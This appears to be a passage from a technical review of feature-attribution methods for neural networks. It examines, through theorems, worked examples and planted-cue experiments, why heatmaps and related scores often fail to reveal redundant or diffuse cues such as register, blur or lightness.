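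More masks would not help much. A word matters only if exactly 19 of the other 59 remain, so with unlimited masks its coefficient would approach 0.0024. A linear fit would explain only about 3% of the variation in the output. The result depends heavily on how many formal words the model needs:

| Formal words needed, out of 60 | Score from removing one word | Shapley value | Linear coefficient with half the words masked |
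|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.017 | below 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.0024 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.017 | below 0.0001 |

The fit works well when the masks leave about as many words as the model needs. For a threshold of 20, masking two thirds of the words would raise the coefficient to about 0.11, but a user who doesn't suspect register has no reason to choose that rate. The Shapley column's weakness is that its values are the same whether the model needs one formal word or all 60.

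ContextCite also favors explanations with few parts. It is fitted with the LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so pushes small ones to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by showing that only a handful of sources are usually relevant to a statement. However, they count a source as relevant only if removing it changes the probability of the response by at least a factor of two, and none of the 60 words would meet that criterion.

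Real models often seem to have redundant evidence, though not always to this extreme. Jiang, Khorram and Li, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence when the rest of the picture was blurred. ResNet-50 had an average of 6.8 such sets per picture, with about seven patches each. LeViT-256, a newer network, averaged 12.6 sets of 5.5 patches. The sets can overlap, so they are not all independent evidence, but a single heatmap can't show that each would be enough on its own.

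Language models can also draw on what they learned in training, so a fact may be redundant even if it appears only once in the prompt. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether attribution can show where the claims in a model's answer came from. Leave-one-out reached an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random masks per claim, reached 0.507 on one of them, indistinguishable from guessing. According to the paper, a model can often produce the same claim from its remaining sources or from memory, so removing a passage has little effect whether or not the model used it.

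A score of zero can also mislead. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends a leave-one-out method to separate the influence of the context from knowledge stored in the model. If no part of the context has a positive score, the method labels every part as a case of stored knowledge. In the 60-word example, this rule would attribute the output to stored knowledge, even though the prompt's register fully determines it.

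### Different cues, identical maps

Even an exact map with no redundancy can fail to show which cue a network uses. In the earlier example of sorting pictures of stars and moons, a picture might contain a white moon of 1,000 pixels on black. One network counts the white pixels and divides by 1,000. Another adds up the brightness inside the outline where the moon normally appears, subtracts the brightness outside it, and divides by 1,000.

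Both networks output 1. For both, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values, computed from a black baseline, give each moon pixel a score of 0.001 and each background pixel zero. If the white pixels were scattered over the picture, the first network would still output 1, but the second would not. The map is therefore the same whether the network uses a diffuse cue (the number of white pixels) or a shape in a fixed place.

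Two networks can even use the same property in opposite ways and get the same map. Suppose a picture's average brightness $m$ is 0.5. One network outputs $m$. The other's output rises from 0 to 1 as $m$ goes from 0 to 0.25, then falls steadily, passing 0.5 at $m=0.5$. From a black baseline, integrated gradients gives pixel $i$ a score of $x_i/n$ for both networks, because only the total change in output along the path matters. But making the picture slightly lighter raises the first output and lowers the second.

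*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per element, then each element's score depends only on its own function.

Consider a model that depends on a single element. Completeness forces that element's score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline (or the average output, if there are several baselines). One can therefore choose any behavior near the input and bend the function farther away until the score has any desired value. Now suppose a user wants to tell from the score whether the output rises or falls as the element increases. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer for models of each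 kind. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than ignoring the score and tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the element can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single elements to groups, so it also applies when a heatmap's scores are added up over a region.

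This is a worst case over all such models, and training might produce only the better-behaved ones. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing an element would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that element. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests changed one pixel by at most a tenth of its range, which is a much finer question than whether a network uses a hospital tag.

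The theorem shows that an attribution score alone does not determine what would happen if the input changed. This is as true for a tag as for lightness, so the theorem can't explain why diffuse cues would be harder to find.

To find out whether a model's output depends on a given element of the input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model. They show that if the output can't change too abruptly, enough random tests will reveal whether the dependence exists. In their example, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence on ten pixels over 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of elements that vary separately. But lightness can vary as a single quantity, and their formula then requires only five runs with the same settings, so a diffuse cue takes few runs to test once somebody has thought of it.

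Correlations in the training data also make the scores ambiguous. Formal words tend to occur together, so networks that do equally well may rely on different ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no method can at once rank them all, reflect each individual model and give the same ranking after retraining. They checked the proof with the program Lean. For two interchangeable features, the order can flip in up to half of retrainings. Averaging the scores of many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves such features tied. The result concerns a feature's importance across a whole data set, not its score for one input. Still, if 60 formal words are interchangeable, a tie is the accurate answer, and any list of the five most important words would reflect chance differences in training.

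### Which output to explain

These examples assume there is one output. But a language model produces its response one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of the credit for "noir" goes to the preceding words, "Le chien est". If only the prompt can receive credit, the credit goes mainly to "black".

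Nguyen used integrated gradients on 120 short factual questions to compare giving credit to every earlier token with giving credit only to the prompt. When every earlier token could receive credit, 29% went to the model's own response, 25% to the question, and most of the rest to tokens that mark the chat format. When only the prompt could receive credit, the five highest-scoring prompt tokens overlapped by only 56% on average with those in the first analysis.

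This choice probably matters even more for register. Suppose a formal prompt leads to a formal response. By the fiftieth word, the response contains plenty of evidence that the next word should be formal. A next-token attribution may then assign most of the score to the response, even though the prompt set its register.

The alternative is to explain the whole response $y$, usually through the logarithm of its probability given the prompt $x$:

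$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before $y_t$. Small effects can add up in this sum. If a formal prompt adds 0.05 to each of 200 terms, the total rises by 10, which makes the response about 22,000 times more likely.

However, this calculation changes the prompt while keeping the original response. Once the response contains a few formal words, they make later formal words likely, so the prompt's influence may appear mostly in the opening tokens. Generating a new response would reveal more of the influence, but Nguyen notes that this answers a different question. The probability also depends on the exact wording of the response, so removing a fact from the prompt could lower the probability far more than changing the register would. A better target for register would be the difference in log-probability between a formal and a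 casual response with the same content.

The scale of the score also affects how prompt tokens are ranked. Nguyen attributed the same tokens using their probability, their log-probability and their logit, the raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The resulting rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

How redundant the words appear can depend partly on whether their effect is measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose the model in the 60-word example has no hard threshold, and each formal word adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the output. If the log-odds are zero at 20 words, they are 20 at 60 words. Removing one word then lowers the probability by only about a billionth, but the log-odds by 0.5. ContextCite fits its linear model to log-odds, so it could recover these effects exactly if it did not shrink its estimates. It would still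 fail if the log-odds themselves leveled off as the number of formal words grew.

In some language models, completeness fails. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, and the selection can switch abruptly along the path of integrated gradients. In Nguyen's experiments on one such model, the typical gap between the total score and the true change in output was still 47% after 200 steps. Freezing the selection reduced it to 17%. The impossibility theorem does not cover a method that is incomplete in this way. The scores were still informative, since for 91% of the output tokens, removing tokens in the order of their scores had more effect than removing them in a random order.

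### Scoring groups and interactions

An obvious response to all these problems is to score elements together, and *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for doing so. The argument concerns how well individual scores can predict the effect of removing any subset of elements. Suppose the output is 1 if all $d$ elements are present and 0 otherwise. No set of individual scores is then right for every subset, because removing one element lowers the output by 1 and so does removing ten. Scores of $1/d$ each predict too small a drop for removing one element, and scores of 1 each predict too large a drop for removing ten.

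You et al. computed the smallest possible total error for 2 to 20 elements and conjecture that it grows exponentially. This total covers every subset of the elements, and the number of subsets also grows exponentially. At 20 elements, their fitted curve gives a total of about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets, or an average error of 0.18. They prove a similar limit for adding elements to an empty input, using a function with two overlapping groups. For that function, the fitted total at 20 elements is only about 200. These results show that individual scores can't be exact for such functions, but they don't show that the scores are useless for most subsets.

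Scoring groups of elements instead of single elements can reduce the error to zero. A function that is a sum of $m$ products needs at most $m$ groups, provided each group contains the elements of one product. This works well when the output needs all the elements of a few groups, but badly when the elements are redundant. In the 60-word example, any 20 words are enough and no 19 are, so an exact account of what happens as words are added needs a separate group for every set of 20, which means more than $4\times10^{15}$ groups.

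Coarser groups avoid this explosion but can bring back the original problem. If the 60 words are spread evenly over three paragraphs, each paragraph is sufficient on its own, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Removing a group has an effect only if it contains at least 41 of the words. With a handful of groups, it is possible to test every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for the five components of an AI agent's instructions, which takes 32 combinations. Doing the same for 60 separate words would take about $10^{18}$ combinations.

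Another option is to learn the groups. You et al. build a classifier that selects up to 20 groups of image patches, runs an existing network on each group and adds up the weighted results, so the prediction is by construction a sum of group scores. This takes 20 runs per image, and the error rate on ImageNet rose from 9.7% for the original network to 26.7%. Each group is also still a set of places, covering 20% of the patches. If the network used average lightness, the user would learn which patches went into the answer but not that their lightness mattered.

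Interaction scores keep the individual elements but measure how they combine. For two elements $i$ and $j$, *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses

$$I_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random set of the other elements, with every size equally likely. If either of two words is enough on its own, the score is $1-1-1+0=-1$, and the negative sign points to redundancy. Among the 60 words, however, the bracket is $+1$ when $S$ contains 18 words, $-1$ when it contains 19, and zero otherwise. The two cases cancel, so every pairwise score is exactly zero.

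Finding the pattern requires looking at interactions among more elements, and the number of these interactions grows quickly. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that earlier methods consider on the order of $n^d$ interactions among up to $d$ of $n$ elements and become impractical beyond about 20 elements. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few elements. In "Her acting never fails to impress", scores for individual words assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies their interaction.

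SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one input with 100 elements and interactions among up to five of them. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold by assuming that when a large interaction matters, most of the smaller ones inside it matter too. They point out that the problem is exponentially hard without such assumptions.

A model with the 60-word rule would violate the assumption of few, small interactions, but real models may satisfy it. On a sample of movie reviews and captioned images, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until it explained more than 90% of the variation in the model's output under random masking. Sentiment often builds up over a whole review, so this result is encouraging for some diffuse cues. But reviews also contain many words like "terrible" that reveal the sentiment on their own, and a formal text may have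 no single word that reveals its register.

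## Tests of image explanations with planted cues

Calculations on simple functions can show how a heatmap might hide a diffuse cue, but not how often this happens with trained networks. Tests with planted cues can measure how often it does. However, most of these tests confine the cue to part of the image, so they give better evidence about the effect of a cue's visibility than about the effect of its spread.

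### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They class the blur as not visible. The images were hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They paired each cue with one class, such as "pre-puberty", and used the spurious score to confirm that the networks had learned the cue.

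Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heatmap: the plain gradient; integrated gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. Two random images score close to 0. The researchers treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

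The study uses a different measure for each of three situations. In the first, a user already suspects the cue and looks at an image that contains it. The heatmap should mark only the cue, so the researchers compared it with an ideal map that does. In the second, a user suspects nothing and may see only images without the cue. The researchers compared heatmaps of such images from a network that relied on the cue with heatmaps from a normal network. If the two look the same, they cannot alert the user. The third situation is a false alarm. To estimate this risk, the researchers repeated the comparison on images with the cue, where similar heatmaps would suggest that a user might wrongly conclude that a normal network relies on it.

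The table shows the average similarity to the ideal map for networks that relied on the cue.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knees, tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, blur | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
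| Dogs, blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Every method did much worse on the blur, even though the comparison assumes a user who knows what to look for. The blur figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference.

False alarms are a problem even for the tag. On dog pictures with a tag, the gradient heatmaps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.76 to the map that marks only the tag, compared with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

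On images without the tag, the heatmaps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, except with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue. But this similarity is weak by their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. It is hard to say why, because heatmaps from normal networks may also differ between training runs, and the scores were calibrated against random images instead of pairs of normal networks.

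The blur covers much more of the image than the tag does, so the two cues differ in area as well as visibility. An earlier experiment helps separate these effects. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed birds in front of skies and dogs in front of bamboo forests. The network they trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal. They compared heatmaps from 15 methods with a map that marked the whole background. The similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.08 for the other two. Most of these methods can therefore detect a cue that covers a large region if it is as conspicuous as bamboo, although the networks and images differed from those in the blur experiment.

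The 2020 study also reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.98, but from a more lenient comparison, in which the researchers weighted the reference map by the method's own heatmap for the background without the animal. A high score means that the method marked the background similarly with and without the animal, but it could have marked the wrong parts both times.

### Concept vectors and influential training images

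Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with 325 images for each concept and trained the linear classifier 100 times to rule out chance results. When they tested for the planted cue itself, TCAV distinguished networks that relied on the tag or the stripes from normal ones. It failed to do so for the blur, even though a concept vector does not have to correspond to a location. False alarms were less of a problem than with heatmaps.

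Weak reliance on the cue is unlikely to explain the failure on blur, since adding the blur switched most images to the cue's class. One possible reason is that TCAV measures the effect of a small step along the concept's direction, while the spurious score measures the effect of adding the whole cue. Another is that there may be no single direction in the activations that separates blurred backgrounds from sharp ones. The study does not test either explanation.

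TCAV also gave no indirect sign of the planted cues. For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ detectably between normal networks and networks that relied on a planted cue, so a user who never thought to test "tag" would have seen nothing unusual.

ACE, an automatic version of the method, cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so the user doesn't have to choose them. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Diffuse cues are hard for ACE to capture because a property such as the lightness of a whole picture is not confined to a segment.

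They also tested influence functions, which rank training images by estimating how the error on a test image would change if each training image counted for more. For test images with a planted cue, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue if the network relied on it, and this also held for the blur. The ranking is useful for diffuse cues because it shows whole images, so a shared property need not have a location. But the user has to start from an image that contains the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common. If those images also come from the right class, the user may well take that as a sign that the network is working properly.

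### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had little or no familiarity with machine learning. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images. The researchers told one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on shortcuts.

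Participants who received neither a warning nor an explanation gave both the normal network and the one with a shortcut a median rating of 4. Among participants who were not warned, each of the three explanations lowered the median for the network with the shortcut to 3, meaning they were undecided about it. The influential images also lowered the rating of the normal network to 3. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw TCAV rejected the network with the shortcut, giving it a median of 2. The warning alone did not help, as participants who received it without an explanation rated the network with the shortcut 4 and the normal one 3.

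The 54 participants in the 2020 study had an easier task, since the shortcut was a conspicuous background. Their median ratings for the network that used it were 2 with the gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Most said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the network. They rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. A shortcut does not cause wrong predictions as long as the cue still predicts the label.

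These studies suggest that whether a user already suspects a cue matters at least as much as the explanation. This is likely to be a bigger problem for diffuse cues. A user who sees a bright patch over a tag in a heatmap can think to test the tag, but there is no comparable hint in a heatmap from a network that uses a blur.

### Forcing the network to use the cue

In the experiment with skies and bamboo, the network may also have learned to recognize the animals, even if the background predicts the label perfectly. When Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was highly accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone, so a heatmap that marked an animal was not necessarily wrong.

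*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* changes the labels so that a network needs the planted cue to predict them. It takes photographs of two similar bird species, keeps each label with probability $r$ and swaps it otherwise. At $r=0.5$ the labels are random, so the birds don't help to predict them. It then alters every image whose new label is positive. A network that classifies these images with more than 95% accuracy must be using the alteration.

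Zhou and colleagues used five alterations: a blur around the edge of the image, a dimmed center, a vertical stripe with shifted colors, a vertical stripe of random pixels, and a watermark with random digits. Of 100 networks, 70 passed the 95% mark. For these, they calculated the share of each heatmap's importance that fell inside the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five heatmap methods achieved that consistently. The best was a gradient-based version of SHAP, which on average placed 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image. A heatmap that didn't depend on the network would have placed about 40% there.

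The watermark cue was often easier to detect in images with the watermark than in images without it. The watermark's absence is equally good evidence for the negative class, but there is no object to mark. A lightness cue has a similar problem in both its dark and light versions, since neither adds an object to the picture.

The researchers also checked whether the heatmaps changed as networks came to depend less on the alteration. Suppose a network is always right, and the bird alone allows an accuracy of at most $r$. Dividing the improvement over guessing by Shapley values gives the bird a share of at most

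$$\frac{\tfrac12(r-0.5)}{0.5}=r-0.5$$

so the alteration deserves at least $1.5-r$. At $r=0.5$ this is everything, and at $r=1$ it is half. With SHAP, the watermark's share of the importance fell clearly as $r$ rose. There was no such trend for the other alterations, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the visibility of each alteration over five levels while keeping its region fixed. For example, they blurred the edges over distances from 2 to 10 pixels and enlarged the watermark's text from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP placed more importance on larger watermarks, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. This complicates the contrast between the tag and the blur, because if a blur remains hard to find when it is strong enough to see, low visibility cannot be the only reason methods miss it.

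Part of the explanation may be that a cue can be obvious to a person without being prominent in the pixel values. A larger watermark adds bright pixels and sharp edges, whereas a stronger blur removes edges and stronger dimming lowers pixel values. If heatmaps tend to highlight bright pixels and edges regardless of what the network has learned, they will highlight watermarks and miss blurs.

### Heatmaps that follow salience

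Clark and colleagues tested this possibility directly. They overlaid a translucent logo with text on pictures of cats and dogs, covering about 12% of the pixels. Besides the networks for which the watermark predicted "dog", they trained networks on pictures in which half of each class had the watermark, which made it uninformative, and networks on pictures without it. They trained 25 networks of each kind, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points. They then tested every network on the same pictures, with and without the watermark.

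They measured the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area, divided by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture:

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, averaged over the color channels, $W$ is the watermarked area and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. A value of 1 means the area receives no special attention. If heatmaps reveal shortcuts, the value should be much higher for networks that learned to use the watermark.

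With integrated gradients, it was about 1.8 for those networks, 1.7 for networks trained with an uninformative watermark, and 2.4 for networks that had never seen one. On pictures without the watermark, it was between 1.0 and 1.2 for all three. The pattern was similar for the other methods, which were gradient SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution (another way of passing the output back through the layers, keeping only positive signals). Moving the watermark to a random position in each picture made little difference.

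Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. Including networks that had never seen the watermark raised the share explained by training condition to between 8% and 31%, largely because its relative importance was highest in those networks, which could not have learned it as a shortcut.

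An edge-detection filter, which uses only the image and no network, gave a value of about 1.7, so it marked the watermark about as strongly as integrated gradients did for networks that relied on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues tested whether edges or brightness mattered more by reversing how they stored the pictures, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. But gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same, except for networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the other version of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

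With a baseline of zeros, the integrated gradients formula always gives a pixel stored as 0 a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. Whether 0 represents black or white is only a convention, but it can determine whether a watermark appears in the heatmap.

The heatmaps may still have been right about the calculation in each network. A network trained with an uninformative watermark may need to detect it to subtract it from the animal underneath. A watermark may also disrupt a network that has never seen one, and the accuracy of these networks did fall slightly on watermarked pictures. In both cases the watermarked pixels affect the output. The researchers also took the absolute value of every score, which discards the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat". A network that had learned the shortcut might have stood out more if they had kept the sign. But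 a user who looks for bright areas in a heatmap still could not have told which networks had learned it.

### Lightness as a shortcut

Clark and colleagues' second experiment used lightness, a cue that affects the whole picture. There were three training sets, each with 21,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The first had darker animals and lighter vehicles. In the second, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter lighter, so lightness didn't indicate the class. The third had normal lightness throughout.

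The networks that learned the shortcut had an AUROC of 0.97 when lightness correlated with the class, 0.64 when it did not, and 0.87 when lightness was normal throughout the test set. The other networks scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on every test set.

The experiment gave the attribution methods a good chance of finding the shortcut, because the networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs instead of the usual red, green and blue. A method could assign importance to the lightness values as a group, without marking any particular place in the picture. The researchers measured the total importance of the lightness values relative to the average for the three groups.

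For four of the five methods, this measure was high for light pictures and low for dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. The raw pixel values had the same pattern. If the measure reflected what a network had learned, it should have been higher for the networks with the shortcut, and it should have risen for both dark and light pictures, because darkness predicted "animal" just as lightness predicted "vehicle".

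Deconvolution was the exception, giving lightness slightly more importance in both dark and light pictures for networks with the shortcut, with no noticeable difference for networks without it. This is the correct pattern, but the effect was small. In the watermark experiment, deconvolution was no better than the other methods at separating informative watermarks from uninformative ones, so relying on it would be risky.

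The baseline probably contributed to the result. With mid-gray as the baseline, integrated gradients would give large absolute scores to very dark pixels as well as very light ones. That might remove the difference between dark and light pictures, but for every network, including those that ignored lightness. Clark and colleagues also used only one type of CNN for each task and each method's default settings, so other combinations could do better.

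The lightness experiment does not show that attribution fails because a cue is diffuse, since attribution also failed on the watermark, which is localized. Both experiments tested whether the heatmap distinguishes a network that learned the cue from one that did not, and on that test the spread of the cue made no clear difference. The experiments did not match the strength of the cues or use the same measure, so they cannot reveal a smaller difference.

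In practice, however, the two failures have different consequences. The watermark appeared in every network's heatmaps, so a user would have noticed it and could then have removed it from some pictures to see whether the predictions changed. This one extra test would correct the false alarm by showing which networks did not depend on the watermark. A heatmap that follows the light parts of a photograph looks like the photograph, so few users would think of changing the lightness of the whole picture.

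### Studies with better results

Some planted-cue tests have produced much more favorable results. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the diseased training cases. They found that SHAP could reliably detect the use of such cues, as could Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on these maps.

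One reason for the difference is the choice of test images. Sun and colleagues used only images for which adding the cue reversed the network's diagnosis, so they knew the cue mattered to the output they were explaining. Clark and colleagues used every test image, including those in which the watermark had little effect on the output. A method can do well at marking a cue that decided the diagnosis and still mark the same cue when it is irrelevant.

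The name "SHAP" also covers different procedures. Sun et al. used a version that hides groups of neighboring pixels and runs the network again, so its scores come from changes in the output. Zhou et al. and Clark et al. used versions that rely on gradients. In Sun et al.'s comparison, gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation marked the cue about equally whether or not the network had learned it.

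Even so, the shape of the cue mattered. SHAP located the tag extremely well but the vertical lines poorly, probably because a small tag can fit inside one group of pixels and a long line cannot. Only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way people could easily interpret, but it is a different classifier, so it cannot explain a network that is already trained.

All three cues were localized. The study's main measure is the share of the cue's pixels that are among the 10% of the image's pixels with the highest scores, and it would not work for a diffuse cue. If the cue covers 40% of the image, this share can be at most 25%. If it covers the whole image, the share is always 10%, whatever the heatmap looks like.

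Other favorable results also involve small, distinct objects. The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a network that learned to associate a white 5×5-pixel square in the corner of an image with cars. It reports that on images with the square, 96% of gradient heatmaps and 100% of Grad-CAM heatmaps focused on the corner. On images without it, the figures were 56% and 92%. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that finds the training images most responsible for an error and marks the pixels in them that contributed to it. As a planted patch became more common in the training data, more of the marked pixels fell inside the patch.

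### A trained reader in place of a person

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of localized and diffuse cues. They used two sets of simple computer-generated images and planted one of three cues in them, either a small square, a vertical stripe, or random noise added to every pixel. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network being explained relied on the cue. The classifier learned from explanations of 140 of the networks, and its score is its accuracy on explanations of the other 60, where guessing would score 0.5.

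This score has a basis in information theory. If both kinds of network are equally common, the classifier's expected loss in bits satisfies

$$\ell\ge1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. A perfect classifier would reach this limit and so measure the divergence. Because real classifiers rarely came close enough, Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

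They tested heatmaps from integrated gradients, influential training images, and concept extraction, which predicts named properties of an image from the network's activations.

| | Square | Stripe | Noise on every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, heatmap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, influential images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Flat shapes, concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3D scenes, heatmap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
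| 3D scenes, influential images | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3D scenes, concepts | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score was above chance. For heatmaps, spreading the cue over the whole image lowered accuracy by about a tenth on the flat shapes and hardly at all on the 3D scenes. The heatmaps therefore contained a good deal of information about reliance on a diffuse cue.

This is compatible with the results of Clark and colleagues, who found that learning the shortcut changed the watermark's importance only slightly, but consistently. A classifier trained on thousands of heatmaps can learn to recognize small, consistent differences, while a person looking at the heatmaps of one network has nothing to compare them with.

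However, the classifier may not have used the heatmaps as explanations. Cardozo and colleagues also constructed ideal heatmaps, which marked the stripe, or the place where it should have been, whenever the network used it, and otherwise marked the shape. When an image had no stripe and its class was unrelated to the stripe, the ideal heatmaps were the same for both kinds of network, so the classifier could do no better than chance. With real heatmaps of the 3D scenes, its accuracy on such images was at least 98% for every cue. It must have used some other trace of how the networks had been trained, and that trace need not reveal what the cue is. For instance, networks trained on noisy images might have smoother gradients everywhere.

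The classifier was also trained on networks with the same planted cue, so the researchers had to know the cue in advance. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut lacks that advantage. An auditor using the method on a network from elsewhere would have to guess the cue, train dozens of similar networks with and without it, and hope that the differences carried over. If they can guess the cue, it is much less work to change it in the input and see whether the output changes.

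## Attribution to frequencies and image properties

Integrated gradients can identify a single frequency as the cue if it scores waves instead of pixels. This suggests keeping the attribution method and changing what it scores. The network can still take pixels as input and does not need retraining.

### Placing a transform before the model

Let $T$ be a transform with an inverse, such as the Fourier transform, and let $z=T(x)$ be the coefficients of the input $x$. The inverse turns $z$ back into $x$, so

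$$f(x)=f\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)=g(z)$$

The new model $g$ applies the inverse transform and then the original network $f$. It gives the same output as $f$, but its inputs are coefficients, so an attribution method scores coefficients. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for signals such as sound recordings in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* and called the added step a virtual inspection layer.

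For the Fourier transform they also derive a shortcut that starts from existing scores for the $N$ points in time. Suppose point $n$ has value $x_n$ and score $R_n$, and wave $k$ has amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$. If the transform and its inverse both carry a factor of $1/\sqrt N$, the wave's score is

$$R_k=\frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

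The ratio $R_n/x_n$ is the credit per unit of signal at time $n$, and the rest of each term is wave $k$'s contribution to the signal at that time. The wave scores add up to the same total as the time scores. Vielhaben and colleagues set the ratio to zero where the signal is exactly zero, although the output may still depend on that point.

One test of the method used artificial signals made of waves and noise, in which a small network had to detect which of four frequencies were present. The scores for points in time were almost uniform. Across frequencies, the method gave 94% of the positive credit to the correct ones when there was little noise and 80% when there was a lot, compared with 51% and 46% for the plain gradient.

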